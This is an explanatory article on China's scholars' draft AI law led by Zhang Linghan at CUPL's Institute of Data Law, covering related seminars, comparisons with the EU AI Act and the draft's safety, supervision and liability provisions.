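# The CUPL Institute of Data Law's seminars on AI legislation and the scholars' draft AI law

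## The institute, Zhang Linghan and the role of scholars' drafts in Chinese lawmaking

The Institute of Data Law (数据法治研究院) is part of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), a public university in Beijing. The institute has held seminars on generative AI and on AI legislation. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the institute, led the scholars who published a full draft of a national AI law on 16 March 2024. The draft is titled 人工智能法（学者建议稿）, or "Artificial Intelligence Law (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars)". The scholars' draft has no legal force, and as of early November 2026 China still had no dedicated national AI law. The influence such a draft can have depends on who wrote it and on how China makes its laws.

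### The institute

Shi Jianzhong, a specialist in competition law, heads the institute. According to CUPL's *SHI Jianzhong* (2024), he has been a vice president of the university since 2015 and also directs its Center for Competition Law. Legal Daily's *聚中外法治智慧 绘数智治理蓝图* (2026), a report on a symposium the institute co-hosted in October 2026, lists him as head of both the institute, which now also uses the name School of Data Law (数据法学院), and a data-law laboratory under a Ministry of Education programme. Public accounts of the institute give no founding date, but it existed by 2024, because Zhang (2024) gave it as her address in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?").

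Much of the institute's work concerns data as an economic good. In *数据分层确权的法理构造*, Shi (2025) argued that Chinese law's vagueness about who owns data discourages firms from supplying them and makes trade in them risky. He proposed assigning rights in layers. One layer separates the people and organisations whom the data describe from those who collect and process them; others sort the data by type, split ownership into several rights, and vary how strong each right is. The aim is to let data circulate while still protecting the people they describe.

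AI is one of several subjects the laboratory works on. One of the three main sessions at the October 2026 symposium covered AI governance, the regulation of algorithms and legal liability. Speakers discussed personalised pricing by algorithm, product liability for AI, the ethical risks of agents with human-like personas, and platforms that favour their own services. The laboratory also builds software. Legal Daily reported that at the opening the laboratory released a tool for studying the rules that platforms impose and an international version of a system for fair-competition review, the procedure by which Chinese authorities check whether government measures would distort competition. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) covers a December 2025 op-ed in which Shi himself urged Beijing to move AI legislation forward.

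The institute has more than one English name and can be confused with other bodies. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, calls it the "Institute of Data Law" in *Zhang Linghan*, while Tsinghua University's *ZHANG Linghan* calls it the "Institute of Data Law and Governance". CUPL also has a separate centre for AI law, which its College of Comparative Law set up in 2018 with scholars from several of the university's law schools and adjunct researchers from outside (CUPL 2022). East China University of Political Science and Law, in Shanghai, has a Digital Rule of Law Institute, whose name is close to a literal translation of the Beijing institute's.

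### Zhang Linghan

Zhang studies the law of algorithms and online platforms and has long advised government alongside her research. Her name comes first on the scholars' draft. TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024), a profile in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, credited her with much of China's progress in regulating the field. That assessment is generous and hard to test, since Chinese ministries seldom disclose whose advice they took. Her seats on expert committees at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security are firmer evidence of her influence, because they put her in regular contact with ministries that have a direct stake in AI rules.

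Her interests are most concrete in an interview that the Shanghai news site The Paper published in July 2026, available on NetEase as *法学何为｜张凌寒：法律如何回应人工智能时代的责任追问？* (2026). The interview starts from a case in the Hangzhou Internet Court. A user, Liang, had asked an AI tool about university applications. The tool gave faulty information and, in the same conversation, generated a promise of compensation, and Liang sued the platform to collect. The court held that an AI system cannot bind anyone by a promise, found that the platform had taken reasonable care, and dismissed the claim.

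Zhang did not dispute the outcome. She was concerned about people who suffer real harm from false output but cannot prove it in the form courts expect, because the harm is spread thinly, builds up over time or consists only of a raised risk. Courts often reject such claims for lack of substantial damage. She wants legislators to recognise a category of "data information harm" (数据信息损害), covering non-material injury from the unlawful collection or misuse of personal information, from algorithmic discrimination or from generated falsehoods. Judges could then award standard sums, and public-interest suits could cover cases where large numbers of people each suffer a small loss. Standard sums would relieve plaintiffs of having to provide proof they cannot obtain, but would also overcompensate some who had lost almost nothing.

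She applied similar reasoning to delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers, who take orders from a scheduling algorithm. She argued that, for these workers, an opaque system has partly replaced the due process of ordinary management. She proposed making the algorithms a priority for regulators, bringing in independent testers, and letting workers appeal through both administrative channels and the courts.

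When an AI agent acts on a person's behalf, for example by booking tickets or transferring money, she would first ask whether the act fell within an authorisation that was real, clear and still in effect. A one-time blanket consent would not be enough. If the agent oversteps, she would consider the companies that built and deployed it as well as the user, and divide liability according to who could control the risk, who neglected a duty of care, who profited and who contributed to the damage. The 2024 scholars' draft already has a simpler version of this idea, with separate duties for developers, providers and users.

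The Paper introduced Zhang as head of another CUPL body, the AI law research institute (人工智能法研究院). No public source gives the institute's founding date, explains how it relates to the Institute of Data Law, or shows whether it grew out of the 2018 centre in the College of Comparative Law.

Abroad, Zhang is best known for her seat on the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN Secretary-General set up in October 2023. She was one of two Chinese experts on it, according to Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), an interview from the week after the AI Safety Summit in Britain. She also leads the AI Governance Compass, a bilingual website that explains Chinese AI policy to foreign readers. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author describes her as a close friend, called the scholars' draft a key reference for understanding where Chinese AI governance is heading.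 That judgement is about the draft's usefulness to observers, while its usefulness to legislators depends on procedure.

### From work plan to vote

Under China's Legislation Law, the National People's Congress (NPC), the country's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. Below these rank the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and then the departmental rules of ministries and similar agencies. A ministry cannot use a departmental rule to reduce people's rights or add to their duties unless a law or an administrative regulation gives it a basis to do so.

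A law on a subject like AI usually begins inside the government. Each year the State Council publishes a legislative work plan listing the bills it intends to send to the legislature and the regulations it intends to adopt itself. The Standing Committee has its own plans, one for its five-year term and one for each year. These plans are statements of intent, so bills can stay on them for years, and some are dropped.

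One or more ministries then write a first draft and consult other departments, companies and experts. The Ministry of Justice reviews the draft, circulates it again and tries to settle disputes between agencies over who will have which powers. After approving the bill at an executive meeting, the State Council submits it to the Standing Committee.

The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three sessions, which are held about every two months. Between sessions, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the text, and the Standing Committee's staff office, the Legislative Affairs Commission, publishes it for public comment. The bill passes if a majority of all Standing Committee members vote for it, and the president then promulgates the law. The most fundamental laws go to the full NPC, which meets once a year.

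A scholars' draft is not a step in this sequence. Only certain bodies, including the State Council, the supreme court and the NPC's special committees, or a group of ten Standing Committee members may put a bill before the Standing Committee, so a university cannot. Officials therefore do not have to adopt, answer or read a scholars' draft, and companies do not have to follow it.

Such drafts can matter at the writing stage. The Legislation Law lets official drafters bring in experts on technical subjects, or commission a university or research institute to prepare a text. Scholars can also publish a draft without being asked, hoping that the ministry's drafters will borrow from it. The state-run newspaper Global Times, reporting on the launch of Zhang's draft in March 2024, wrote that scholars usually supply two or three such versions before an important law passes. It gave no examples,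 and the number is better taken as a common practice than as a rule. There have been at least three for AI, including Zhang's. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, had published one in 2023, and Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reported another, from Zhejiang University, in October 2026.

How much a scholars' draft influences the final law depends heavily on timing. In *Forum*, a set of expert comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, Webster and Zhou introduced the CASS draft with a cautionary example from China's privacy law. At the request of a government office, a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua delivered a draft law on personal information protection in 2005, but the official effort then stalled for years. When it resumed in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that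 the old text was of little use, and not much of it is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021. In other cases, Webster noted, scholars' proposals have contributed directly to the draft that the NPC released for comment.

The other channel is personal contact. In June 2024 Peking University Law School held a forum on digital law and AI legislation, which brought together academics who write unofficial drafts and officials who work on the official texts. The officials included the director of the economic law office at the Legislative Affairs Commission and the head of the legal bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Zhang's group had comparable access. Its members came from seven universities and research institutions, and all of them, according to Global Times, had taken part in legislative work before. Such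 access makes it likely that officials knew the draft, but it doesn't show that they used it.

### The starting point in 2023

Two official steps in 2023 gave the scholars their opportunity. One was the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a binding set of rules that took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration published a first version for comment in April, some months after the release of ChatGPT, revised it heavily, and issued the final text in July together with six other departments. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, take responsibility for the content their services generate, and label synthetic images and video. Services that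 could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The revision softened several duties. For example, the April version would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, while the final text requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality.

The Interim Measures are departmental rules, the lowest of the three tiers, and cover only one kind of AI. Qiheng Chen, a contributor to the same DigiChina forum as Webster and Zhou, pointed out that the measures also put companies that build models and companies that sell products based on those models into a single class of service providers. A firm that adapts someone else's model may be unable to explain or correct what that model does. A law could divide the duties between the two and oblige the model's developer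 to help.

The other step was the State Council's 2023 legislative work plan, which listed an AI law among the bills the government was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. Webster dated the announcement to May and described it as quiet. The plan didn't outline the law's contents, which left open the basic choices of whether to create a new regulator, which systems needed a permit, and how to treat open-source models.

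The official text was slow to come. The State Council changed its wording in later plans. In September 2026, Cheng (2026) wrote in the Beijing News commentary *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that China still had no dedicated AI law. The Supreme People's Court had just issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, because judges cannot turn a case away for lack of a statute.

Scholars moved faster. The CASS team published its Model AI Law (人工智能示范法) in August 2023, the month the Interim Measures took effect. It offered the draft as a reference for legislators and expected to revise it. Zhang's group published its own draft seven months later.

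## The seminars and the launch of the draft in March 2024

Few records of the institute's own seminars are public, and no readily available account describes one on the April 2023 version of the Interim Measures. The best-documented meetings are the ones Zhang organised or addressed as a member of the institute, several of them with the University of Hong Kong. These meetings began in autumn 2023, when Chinese scholars were already drafting unofficial AI laws.

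### Talks on data and copyright

On 19 October 2023 Zhang gave an online talk in Mandarin about the data used to build generative AI. The talk is listed in *Regulating Generative AI Talk Series* (2023), a programme from the University of Hong Kong's Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law, which is part of the law faculty. Zhang was to explain how the data is collected, cleaned and labelled, and to discuss the lawsuits that rights holders had begun to file. The discussant was Xu Quanquan, head of AI legal compliance at the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Interim Measures, which include rules on training data, had been in force for two months, so a company lawyer could speak from experience about complying with them.

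In January 2024 Zhang Linghan and Angela Huyue Zhang, then the Hong Kong centre's director, started a series of public dialogues on generative AI with a policy working group of the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which Zhang Linghan leads. The first session, on 26 January, dealt with copyright and drew nearly 7,000 online viewers, according to the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law's *Will the EU's AI Act Have a 'Brussels Effect' on China?* (2024), which also summarises a later session on EU law.

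Zhu Ge, one of the speakers, had presided over a much-discussed case in the Beijing Internet Court. The plaintiff had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the defendant had removed the watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court held that the picture was a work under copyright law and gave the copyright to the plaintiff, who had designed the character, chosen and ordered the prompt words, and selected among the results. James Grimmelmann of Cornell University thought that an American court might well have agreed. He said the US refusals to protect AI images had come at the registration stage, where applicants had named the AI as author or disclosed too little about their own contribution. He was less confident about the underlying doctrine, because copyright protects a particular expression of an idea, and a short prompt may contain little more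 than the idea.

The American speakers also discussed whether developers may train models on copyrighted works. Jason Schultz of New York University warned that licensing works from every rights holder would be extremely costly, so only the wealthiest companies might be able to afford training data. Grimmelmann pointed out that American courts have tended to allow two kinds of copying, and that generative AI fits neither. Search engines copy whole works but don't compete with them, and artists who adapt a work add their own expression. A generative model copies on the scale of a search engine and also produces material that may compete with the originals.

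Seven weeks later, the scholars' draft addressed both questions. Article 23 would protect intellectual property that people create with the help of AI. Article 24 would let developers train on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differs from the data's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would have to mark the source conspicuously, which would be hard to do for a model trained on billions of documents. The 96-article text was probably well advanced by January, so participants in the session more likely discussed questions the drafters were already working on than supplied the answers.

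### The drafters and the launch

The group presented its draft at a conference in Beijing on 16 March 2024, three days after the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act. East China University of Political Science and Law, in Shanghai, published the text the same day through the WeChat account of its Digital Rule of Law Institute. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the seven drafters.

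| Drafter | Position | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Linghan | Professor | China University of Political Science and Law |
| Yang Jianjun | Professor | Northwest University of Political Science and Law |
| Cheng Ying | Senior engineer | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) |
| Zhao Jingwu | Associate professor | Beihang University |
| Han Xuzhi | Associate professor | East China University of Political Science and Law |
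| Zheng Zhifeng | Professor | Southwest University of Political Science and Law |
| Xu Xiaoben | Associate professor | Zhongnan University of Economics and Law |

The drafters came from six universities and CAICT, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Cheng therefore linked them to a ministry that both promotes and regulates the industry. The law firm Akin's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) incorrectly credited the draft to seven law schools.

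Zhang told Global Times that the draft gave directions for future legislation and would show other countries how China proposes to govern AI. Her colleagues presented it mainly as a law to help the industry grow. Zhao said it dealt with practical problems in data, computing power and algorithms. Its provisions on computing power are unusually specific. The state would plan a national network of computing centres and give smaller companies access to public capacity. If the operator of a centre could no longer run it, the authorities could appoint another. For algorithms, the draft provides for an official catalogue of recommended models. It would also have provincial governments build public data pools for AI developers.

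Zhao also said the draft would encourage AI insurance through policy incentives. Article 26 is vaguer, providing that the state encourages developers and providers to buy cover, such as third-party liability insurance, and encourages insurers to design it. The article doesn't require insurance or offer a subsidy for it. Zhao presented public education in digital skills as another safeguard, since better-informed users would be less exposed to the technology's risks.

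Xu said foreign companies would be welcome to develop and provide AI in China and would face no obligations beyond those in existing foreign-investment law. This promise concerns formal duties and leaves current restrictions on foreign investors in place. Other articles could still favour Chinese suppliers in practice by requiring computing centres to use "secure and trustworthy" basic hardware and software, and government buyers to give priority to products they consider safe and reliable. The draft also covers activities outside mainland China that may affect its national security, its public interest or the rights of people there.

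### Cheng Ying's comparison with the EU AI Act

Cheng told Global Times that the EU Act divides AI into four levels of risk, bans some applications and treats eight fields of use as high-risk, while the scholars' draft focuses on critical AI. She called the European approach comprehensive, strict and removed from industrial practice. She also said the Act does not address data use, intellectual property or the needs of particular industries. Cheng helped write the scholars' draft, so she had an interest in presenting it as the more practical text.

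Her outline of the four levels is broadly right. The Act bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring. It requires high-risk systems, including many used in education, employment and the courts, to meet detailed standards before they go on the market. Some other systems must meet transparency requirements, and the rest have no specific requirements. But the four levels omit the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which impose extra duties on those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The two texts are closer on this point than Cheng's contrast implies, because the scholars' draft also counts foundation models above a certain size or scale of use as critical AI, although it gives no figure.

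The draft reserves its special duties for critical AI but would also regulate other systems. Every provider would have to tell users what its product does and what its limits and risks are. Anyone whose interests an AI product might significantly affect could ask for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and have it made again with a person taking part. The EU Act places no such general duties on low-risk systems, though the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has some similar requirements. The Chinese draft could therefore be more demanding than the EU Act for makers of ordinary AI products.

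Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, explained at the Hong Kong dialogue in April that companies can often assess and certify their own systems under the Act, and that regulators do not examine every case. "Strict government regulation" therefore does not describe how the Act works for most companies.

Cheng's claim about data and intellectual property is the weakest. The Act sets quality standards for the data used to train high-risk systems, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It doesn't determine who owns AI-generated work, and the EU's exceptions for mining copyrighted text and data come from a separate copyright directive. Carme Artigas, who led the negotiations that produced the Act, said at the same dialogue that the Act belongs to a wider body of EU law that includes the GDPR and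 the Data Act. Cheng was therefore comparing a broad national statute with one part of the European system.

The draft differs more clearly from the Act in how much of it is about promoting the industry. Eighteen of the draft's 96 articles deal with development, including computing centres, training for specialists and tax credits. The Act supports innovation mainly through measures such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

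### The Hong Kong dialogue on the EU Act

The second session of the Hong Kong series took place online on 26 April 2024, six weeks after the launch. Angela Zhang and Zhang Linghan again convened it, and nearly 6,000 people watched. The European speakers were Hacker and Artigas, who co-chaired the UN advisory body on which Zhang Linghan sat. The Chinese speakers were Zhang Linghan and Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University. They discussed whether the Act would have a "Brussels effect" on China, meaning that the size of the EU's market would lead companies and governments elsewhere to adopt its rules.

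Shen doubted that market size would be enough to spread the Act. He accepted that many Chinese and American companies had complied with the GDPR because they wanted European customers. But he argued that countries study and adapt one another's laws, so the Act would spread only where it met local needs. If it did spread, he argued, it would be because it had captured a consensus. This argument is difficult to test, because a country that copies a rule under commercial pressure can also say that the rule suits it.

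He also thought that the Act defined AI so broadly that it might hold back industry, and that its heavy liability might discourage companies from trying new products. He preferred what he called regulated self-regulation, in which developers build legal values into their systems from the start. Hacker replied that the definition excludes software that follows rules written by people, such as the automatic sums in a spreadsheet. In his view the Act mostly turns good industry practice into law, so responsible developers should find it manageable. Artigas said that an 80 per cent perfect law was better than none, and argued that regulation would help the market by giving a sceptical public more reason to trust AI.

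Artigas and Hacker both described the Act's reach abroad as more limited than the phrase "Brussels effect" suggests. They said that a company must follow the Act when it serves the European market, just as a European company must follow Chinese rules in China. Artigas said that a European firm could develop a social-scoring system, which the Act bans in the EU, and sell it in China. Hacker identified one provision as more intrusive. A company that trained a model in Beijing and offered it in Europe would still have to respect European authors' objections to the use of their work for training, even though copyright law normally does not apply abroad.

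Zhang focused on sorting AI by risk. She said a regulator needs good data to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, and AI has too short a history to provide much. She thought the EU's high-risk list identified important uses more than dangerous ones. Some of those uses, such as self-driving cars, might also become safer as they spread and developers gathered more data, and legal restrictions from the outset might prevent that improvement. The scholars' draft therefore avoids terms such as "high risk" and uses "critical AI" and "special application scenarios" instead. She said this would allow regulators to reassess systems as evidence came in.

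Hacker gave a partial answer, saying that the EU can revise its list and that it exempts minor supporting tasks. For example, software that assesses job candidates is high-risk, but software that schedules their interviews is not. The same reasoning largely covers Zhang's example of a low-risk tool in an important setting, software that helps judges manage their caseloads. Her point about thin evidence stands, but it also applies to her draft, because someone must decide in advance which systems are critical. AI Safety in China (2024), a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, called the draft's criteria vague.

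The speakers disagreed less about general-purpose models. Zhang said her group had argued over how to define them, and whether a model that works in two or three fields counts as general. She also questioned whether breadth makes a model more dangerous, since a small specialised one may be more capable at its task. Hacker had a related worry, that the EU's computing threshold would miss smaller models as they became more powerful. He also regretted that the Act does not require general-purpose models to moderate content, and contrasted this with China's attention to whether outputs fit social values.

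Shen and Hacker differed more sharply over open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Shen said that the scholars' draft would reduce liability for free open-source models unless the provider had acted with intent or gross negligence. He considered this similar to the EU's treatment of high-risk uses, although the EU's risk levels depend mainly on what a system is for rather than on the provider's conduct. Hacker wanted governments to be ready to stop developers from releasing the most capable models openly, because terrorists could misuse them.

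### Later meetings and their influence

In July 2025, CUPL and UNESCO co-hosted a forum on AI policy at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Zhang led two projects launched there, an online map of AI rules around the world and an international research network. Jiang Zeting, chair of CUPL's university council, argued that diverging national rules were obstructing cross-border technical cooperation, as China Daily's *Conference emphasizes need to bolster cross-border AI governance* (2025) reported.

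The institute co-hosted the two-day symposium in October 2026. Participants came from ten countries and the UN's trade and development body, and compared experience with AI legislation in regions including Latin America and Central Asia. Legal Daily reported that the institute also proposed an international alliance to study data and AI law.

Meetings let scholars with no official standing hear objections early. A company lawyer can identify a duty that engineers cannot fulfil, and a judge can explain how a rule works in a real dispute. The Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law reported that, after the launch, Chinese scholars were seeking comments on their proposed AI laws from policymakers and industry experts. Meetings also make a text better known, though viewing figures cannot show whether any official changed their mind. Six of the seven drafters continued the discussion in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*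 (2024), a written symposium in Beihang University's journal.

The influence of public comments is easier to trace in the Interim Measures. The law firm Han Kun compared the April and July versions in *平衡与发展* (2023) and attributed the exemption for research and internal use to public feedback. The scholars' draft could not be compared in this way in May 2026, when the Standing Committee's annual plan still called for research and drafting on an AI bill.

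## Safety duties, supervision and liability in the scholars' draft

Zhang and colleagues put most of the draft's safety rules in four of its nine chapters, which cover the duties of developers and providers, government supervision, special uses of AI, and legal liability. Some duties apply to every company that develops or offers AI, with heavier ones for a company once the government has designated its system as critical AI.

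### What every company would have to do

Before offering a product, developers and providers would have to carry out a security risk assessment (Article 42). It covers possible discrimination, security risks and effects on the public and on individuals. It also covers whether the product has had any ethics review the law requires, and whether the company's safeguards are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk. Companies may do the assessment themselves or hire someone else. They must repeat it after a significant change to the product. They must also keep the report, and a record of how they dealt with its findings, for at least three years. They don't have to send the report to anyone, so for an ordinary product the assessment mostly creates a record that officials or a court can examine later.

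Article 41 requires companies to look for vulnerabilities, including in open-source components, to monitor possible attacks in real time and to keep logs. Their precautions need only match the size and likelihood of the risk, the state of the technology and the cost. This spares small firms some expense, but it also lets any firm argue that doing less was enough. Article 43 requires companies to act immediately on any security incident and to report major ones "promptly". The draft does not define "major" or set a deadline in hours, and it leaves the reporting rules to State Council departments.

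Developers must also work to improve their training data (Article 45). Under Articles 46 and 47, providers must try to prevent false, harmful or illegal output. They must also warn, restrict or cut off customers they find using the service to break the law, and then report the matter to the authorities. Article 48 requires an invisible identifier in AI-generated content so that others can trace it, and a visible label where the content might otherwise mislead the public. China has since adopted binding rules on labelling.

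The draft would require companies to have a licence only where another law or administrative regulation requires one (Article 49), whereas the CASS team's Model AI Law would require licences for a list of activities. Insurers would have a small supervisory role under Article 44. They could inspect an insured company if the contract allows it, and could raise the premium or end the contract if the company neglected safety.

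### Critical AI

Article 50 lists four classes of critical AI:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as the systems that run power grids
- AI that significantly affects a person's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of computing power, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scale of use
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations add

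The authorities, not the companies, identify critical systems and announce the results (Article 62). A provider then has 7 working days from receiving its notice to register on a national AI supervision platform, and the department has 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material (Article 53). No article lets the department refuse the registration or requires the company to withdraw its product in the meantime.

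Once a system is designated, its developers and providers must set up a dedicated security unit, name a person responsible for AI protection and publish that person's contact details (Article 52). At least once a year they must assess the system's security risks, promptly fix any problems and report to the authorities (Article 54). They must tell users about risks they discover and give them a workable way to supervise the system (Article 55). They also need an emergency plan, and may shut the system down temporarily if necessary (Article 56). If the company merges, splits or dissolves, the authorities can direct what happens to the system (Article 57).

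A company may do its yearly assessment in-house, so the government's own checks are important. Article 62 provides for regular official assessments, random inspections and tests, outside audits where necessary, and emergency drills. Officials who find a risk in a random test may propose improvements, but the article does not expressly empower them to order a shutdown.

The draft sets no numerical thresholds for the class of foundation models, and it isn't clear whether a model must be large by all three measures or only one. In the Beihang symposium, Zhang described the class differently, as models that reach a certain level of capability, which size does not always reflect. There is a reasonable case for keeping figures out of a statute. Article 61 requires departments to adjust their grading standards as the technology and its uses change, and Zhang argued that this would avoid uniform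 rules that soon become unsuitable. But until the departments publish a threshold, a company cannot tell whether its next model will qualify. The company would also owe none of the extra duties until it received the notice, and unless the model counted as general AI, the draft would not require the company to tell the government that it had trained an unusually large model.

### Special uses and general AI

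Chapter VI deals with particular uses of AI. Government bodies, courts and medical services could treat an AI decision only as a reference (Articles 69, 70 and 72). Companies would have to prefer a method that avoids biometric data if it did the same job (Article 74). Developers could not design self-driving cars to discriminate unreasonably among other road users in an emergency (Article 75).

The chapter ends with Article 77, a single sentence on general AI. Developers must ensure that the system is safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment means designing and training a system so that its goals and behaviour match human values and intentions. Developers must also regularly assess safety based on the system's risks and capabilities, report the results to the oversight departments, and make the system more transparent and explainable. An assessment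 based on capabilities has to consider what the system could do, including things its developer does not intend to sell. The article does not specify how often developers must assess safety, which tests they must run or whose values the system should match.

Who would have to comply with Article 77 depends on Article 94, which defines general AI as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields. AI Safety in China pointed out that, unlike some Western definitions of AGI, this one does not compare AI with human intelligence. Today's chat models write, translate and program, so they arguably qualify already. In her contribution to the symposium, Cheng Ying used the same Chinese term for the models that the EU regulates as general-purpose AI, which supports that reading. Article 17 suggests a narrower one, because it has the state support work on a "basic theoretical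 system" for general AI, as if the field were still at an early stage. Article 77 would cover many commercial products immediately under the broad reading, but might not apply to any yet under the narrow one.

A more serious gap is that Article 77 requires a developer to report that its system is dangerous, but doesn't state that the developer must then stop training, delay release or withdraw the product. Officials could act indirectly. They could argue that a developer who carried on had failed to "ensure" safety, order a correction and, in a serious case, suspend the business under the general penalty article. If the system were also critical AI, Article 54 would require prompt repairs. Under either route, officials and the company would have to argue about how much danger is acceptable, possibly while the system is still running.

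### Supervision and fines

Under the scholars' draft, existing government departments would supervise AI in their own fields, from the State Council down to the county (Article 59), whereas the Model AI Law would create a single new agency. In the scholars' draft, a national coordinating mechanism would guide strategy, risk management and detailed rules on matters such as critical AI (Article 58). Each department would write rules for its field, organise risk assessments, investigate violations and handle complaints (Article 60). Officials could question people, copy records and inspect premises and, with the department head's approval, could seize equipment (Article 65).

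This arrangement suits a medical device better than a foundation model, which may be used in hospitals, banks and schools at the same time. At the symposium, Cheng cited a British white paper's point that general-purpose models do not fit within any single regulator's remit, and she wanted the law to leave room for later reorganisation. She also reported that companies already saw overlaps between model evaluations and ethics reviews. The draft does not name a lead department for foundation models, so the coordinating mechanism would have to prevent departments from demanding similar work or leaving it to one another.

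Article 66 provides for a pilot scheme in which selected developers and providers would work under agreed conditions for a limited period. Departments could make entry, assessment or auditing easier for them and reduce their legal liability. The draft leaves the entry conditions and the limits of that relief to later rules.

Article 82 sets two tiers of penalties. For an ordinary violation, officials order a correction, issue a warning and confiscate illegal income. They may fine the company up to RMB 1 million only if it refuses to correct the problem. In serious cases, a department at provincial level or above may fine the company up to RMB 50 million (about US$7 million at the May 2024 exchange rate) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. It may also suspend the business, fine responsible managers between RMB 100,000 and RMB 1 million, and bar them from senior posts for a time.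 Companies that run an effective compliance system, cooperate and correct their mistakes could have administrative penalties reduced or waived, and Article 93 extends similar leniency to criminal penalties. Government bodies are ordered to correct violations and the officials responsible are disciplined, but the bodies are not fined (Article 84).

### Who pays for harm

Under Article 85, the provider of an ordinary AI product must compensate people it harms if it failed to meet its duties under the law. A provider of critical AI must compensate them unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

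The Hangzhou chatbot case gives some idea of how much difference that would make. According to People's Court Daily's *全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉* (2026), the chatbot had promised RMB 100,000 and Liang sued for RMB 9,999. The court applied the ordinary fault rule rather than the no-fault rule for defective products, partly because a general chatbot has no specific purpose to test it against and its provider has limited control over each answer. It then looked at the company's precautions, which included prominent warnings about errors and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Liang offered no evidence that he had lost a chance to apply, and the court found that the false answer had not influenced his decision.

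Liang would probably have lost even with a reversed burden of proof. The company had evidence that it had taken care, and Article 85 shifts only the burden of proving fault, so he would still have had to prove damage and its cause. The reversal would help more when the harm is clear but the evidence of fault is in the company's own logs and test records.

Zheng Zhifeng (2024), one of the drafters, wanted to go further than the draft. In *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, he proposed no-fault liability for high-risk AI, a presumption of fault for limited-risk systems and ordinary fault liability for the rest. He argued that this would compensate victims fully and spread the technology's risks fairly. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, warned in the *People's Court Daily* report that strict liability at this early stage could slow innovation. Zheng and Xiao disagree about who should bear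 the loss when reasonable care would not have prevented an accident. Under Article 85, the victim bears it, even for critical AI, if the company can prove that it took reasonable care.

Other articles add ways to claim compensation. Users would pay for harm they cause through their own fault (Article 86). Victims of a defective AI product could also claim against its producer and seller (Article 88), and could seek punitive damages in serious cases if whoever harmed them knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing (Article 89). Prosecutors and consumer organisations could sue when a provider's violation harms large numbers of people (Article 92).

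Article 90 covers products that other companies build on a foundation model. Whoever develops, provides or uses such a product is the first to be liable for unlawful harm. If the foundation model's provider knew or should have known that those parties were using its model illegally and failed to act, it becomes jointly and severally liable, meaning that a victim can collect the whole sum from it. The model's developer must also sign a contract with those parties covering permitted uses, risk handling and liability. Cheng defended this kind of division in the symposium, arguing that the company selling a service often has little control over the underlying model.

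### An example: from release to incident

Suppose the draft were law. Yunshan, an invented company, had a turnover of RMB 4 billion last year. On 1 March it releases a large foundation model through its own chat service and licenses it to other firms, but does not publish the model itself. The model spreads quickly, and on Monday 5 July the authorities notify Yunshan that the model is critical AI. The dates below count from the day after each event and assume no public holidays.

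| Date | Step | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Yunshan completes its risk assessment, and keeps the records for at least three years | 42 |
| 5 July | Yunshan receives notice that the model is critical AI | 53, 62 |
| 14 July | Last day for Yunshan to register | 53 |
| 25 August | Last day for the department to record the filing or ask for more, if Yunshan registers on 14 July | 53 |
| 5 July, next year | Latest date for the first yearly assessment | 54 |

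In November a pharmacy app built on the model gives dangerous advice about combining medicines, and several patients fall ill. The app's operator lacks the licence that Article 72 requires for medical services. Yunshan received complaints about the advice and the missing licence two weeks earlier but ignored them.

Yunshan must immediately activate its emergency plan, take remedial measures and report promptly. The draft sets a time limit in working days for registration but none in hours for the emergency response, although the departments' later reporting rules could set one.

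Officials conclude that Yunshan broke Article 55 by failing to disclose a risk it knew about. If they treat this as an ordinary violation, Yunshan can avoid a fine by correcting it. If they find the circumstances serious, the limit based on turnover would be 5 per cent of Yunshan's RMB 4 billion, or RMB 200 million, which is four times the fixed limit of RMB 50 million. Article 82 joins the two limits with "or" and does not specify which prevails. The two limits are equal at a turnover of RMB 1 billion and the gap widens above that, so the ambiguity would matter most to the largest companies.

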